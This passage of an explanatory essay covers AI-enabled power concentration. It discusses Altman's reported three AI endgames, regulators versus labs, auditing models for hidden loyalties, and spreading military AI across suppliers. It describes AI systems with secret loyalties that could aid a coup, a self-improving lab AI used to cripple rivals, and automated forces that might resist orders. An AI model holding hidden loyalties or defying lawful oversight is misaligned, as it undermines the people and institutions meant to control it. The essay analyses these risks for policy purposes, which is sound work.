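In October 2026 Altman discussed the possibility that one company might defeat all the others. People sometimes describe this as a memo, but the original report, The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI, Including One Where a Single Firm*, says that he told employees about it. The account comes from two unnamed people who knew what he had said. He described three possible endings to the race:

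- An international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency enforces safety standards on every lab. Altman leaned towards this one.
- The main labs merge, or pool their results, in an organization like CERN. He called this the "Demis plan", after Hassabis.
- One lab's AI learns to improve itself, and the lab uses the resulting wealth to deprive its rivals of computing power, or "melt everyone else's GPUs" (the chips that train AI models). He called this the "Eliezer plan", after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

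Sam Altman said of the last of his three AI endgames, "Obviously I think that one's terrible," according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. He had included it only for completeness. Some employees took it as a veiled criticism of Anthropic, because Yudkowsky has ties to some of the company's leading figures.

Altman has said similar things in public. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026) reports that in July he called it terrible for one company, person or model to have more power than the rest of the world combined. He thought this would lead to disaster in the long run even if it made AI safer for a while. In September, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, he said AI could go very badly if humans lost control of the future to it or if power ended up with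 a single person or company.

This is weak evidence of what Altman would do if OpenAI were winning. The head of a lab with strong rivals has good reason to oppose a monopoly, since one of them might get it. Altman also told the staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors, and that it would decide within a year which path to support. If OpenAI's AI started improving itself during that year, the company might end up on the third path without having chosen it.

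On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that competition between companies helps prevent a concentration of power, and proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. But a lab leader who wanted to seize power could still sign the proposal because, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, it doesn't specify who would check the labs or what would happen to one that broke the rules.

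### When oversight shifts the danger

A strong government regulator would make it harder for a lab leader to abuse AI, but some people fear it would also give the government too much control. A state that ran the leading AI project would have the best models as well as the army, the police and the tax office, so its leader might be able to abuse AI without an outside partner. Forethought therefore advises governments to avoid merging the labs into one project unless necessary to reduce other risks.

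Hadshar gives an example of how hard it is to reduce one danger without increasing the other. Auditors who search models for hidden loyalties make it harder for a chief executive to stage a coup. But they would also find any off switch that a well-meaning lab had hidden in its models in case a president misused them. Similarly, officials who watch a lab closely can stop its leader from seizing power, but they can also learn to use its models for their own ends.

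Anthropic's legislative proposals have the same problem. The company has sent members of Congress a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department stop a lab from training or using a model that could cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. A president could threaten to use this power against a lab that refused to build obedient weapons. Amodei's June essay proposes that the government be able to block releases only because of four kinds of risk, with protection against political favouritism. These limits would help only if courts enforced them quickly.

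OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are also setting up a private body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would support independent evaluators inside the labs without giving the president new powers. Meta and Nvidia oppose it because they think it would protect the three largest labs from smaller competitors.

### Dividing access

The other approach is to prevent anyone from having exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Forethought wants labs to share their most powerful systems with several independent institutions, and wants both the executive and the legislature to build technical expertise. Hadshar also favours giving several branches of government the best AI. A court or a congressional committee could then analyse a president's plans as quickly as the president's staff could make them.

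Amodei would also give citizens facing legal or regulatory action by the government a right to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses in the case. He would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the country, and might give judges or a legal review panel an "off switch" for those used abroad.

Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers and never let one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of selling systems with a hidden loyalty, independent of the others. With one supplier, the chance that the whole force is compromised is 5%. With three, it falls to 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least part of the force is compromised rises to about 14%.

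Whether that is an improvement depends on what the other systems do. Davidson thinks that if 10% of an automated army were secretly loyal to one person and the rest did nothing in a crisis, the 10% would be enough. Having several suppliers therefore helps much more if the other systems would actively defend the constitution. Training them to do that is also risky, because a system ready to resist an illegal order might also resist a legal one it has misunderstood.

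Sharing access also makes other risks worse, because each additional institution with a very powerful model is another place where someone could steal or misuse it. Congress and the courts would still depend on the labs to supply and explain their systems. If only one lab had a frontier model, giving every branch of government a copy would leave the lab's chief executive with influence over all of them.

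Forethought thinks these protections must be in place before AI can do much to help with a coup, because a leader who already had such AI could remove many of them. It also thinks powerful people might agree to them now, because Altman, Amodei and Trump, for example, can't be sure that the first person with such a system will be a friend.
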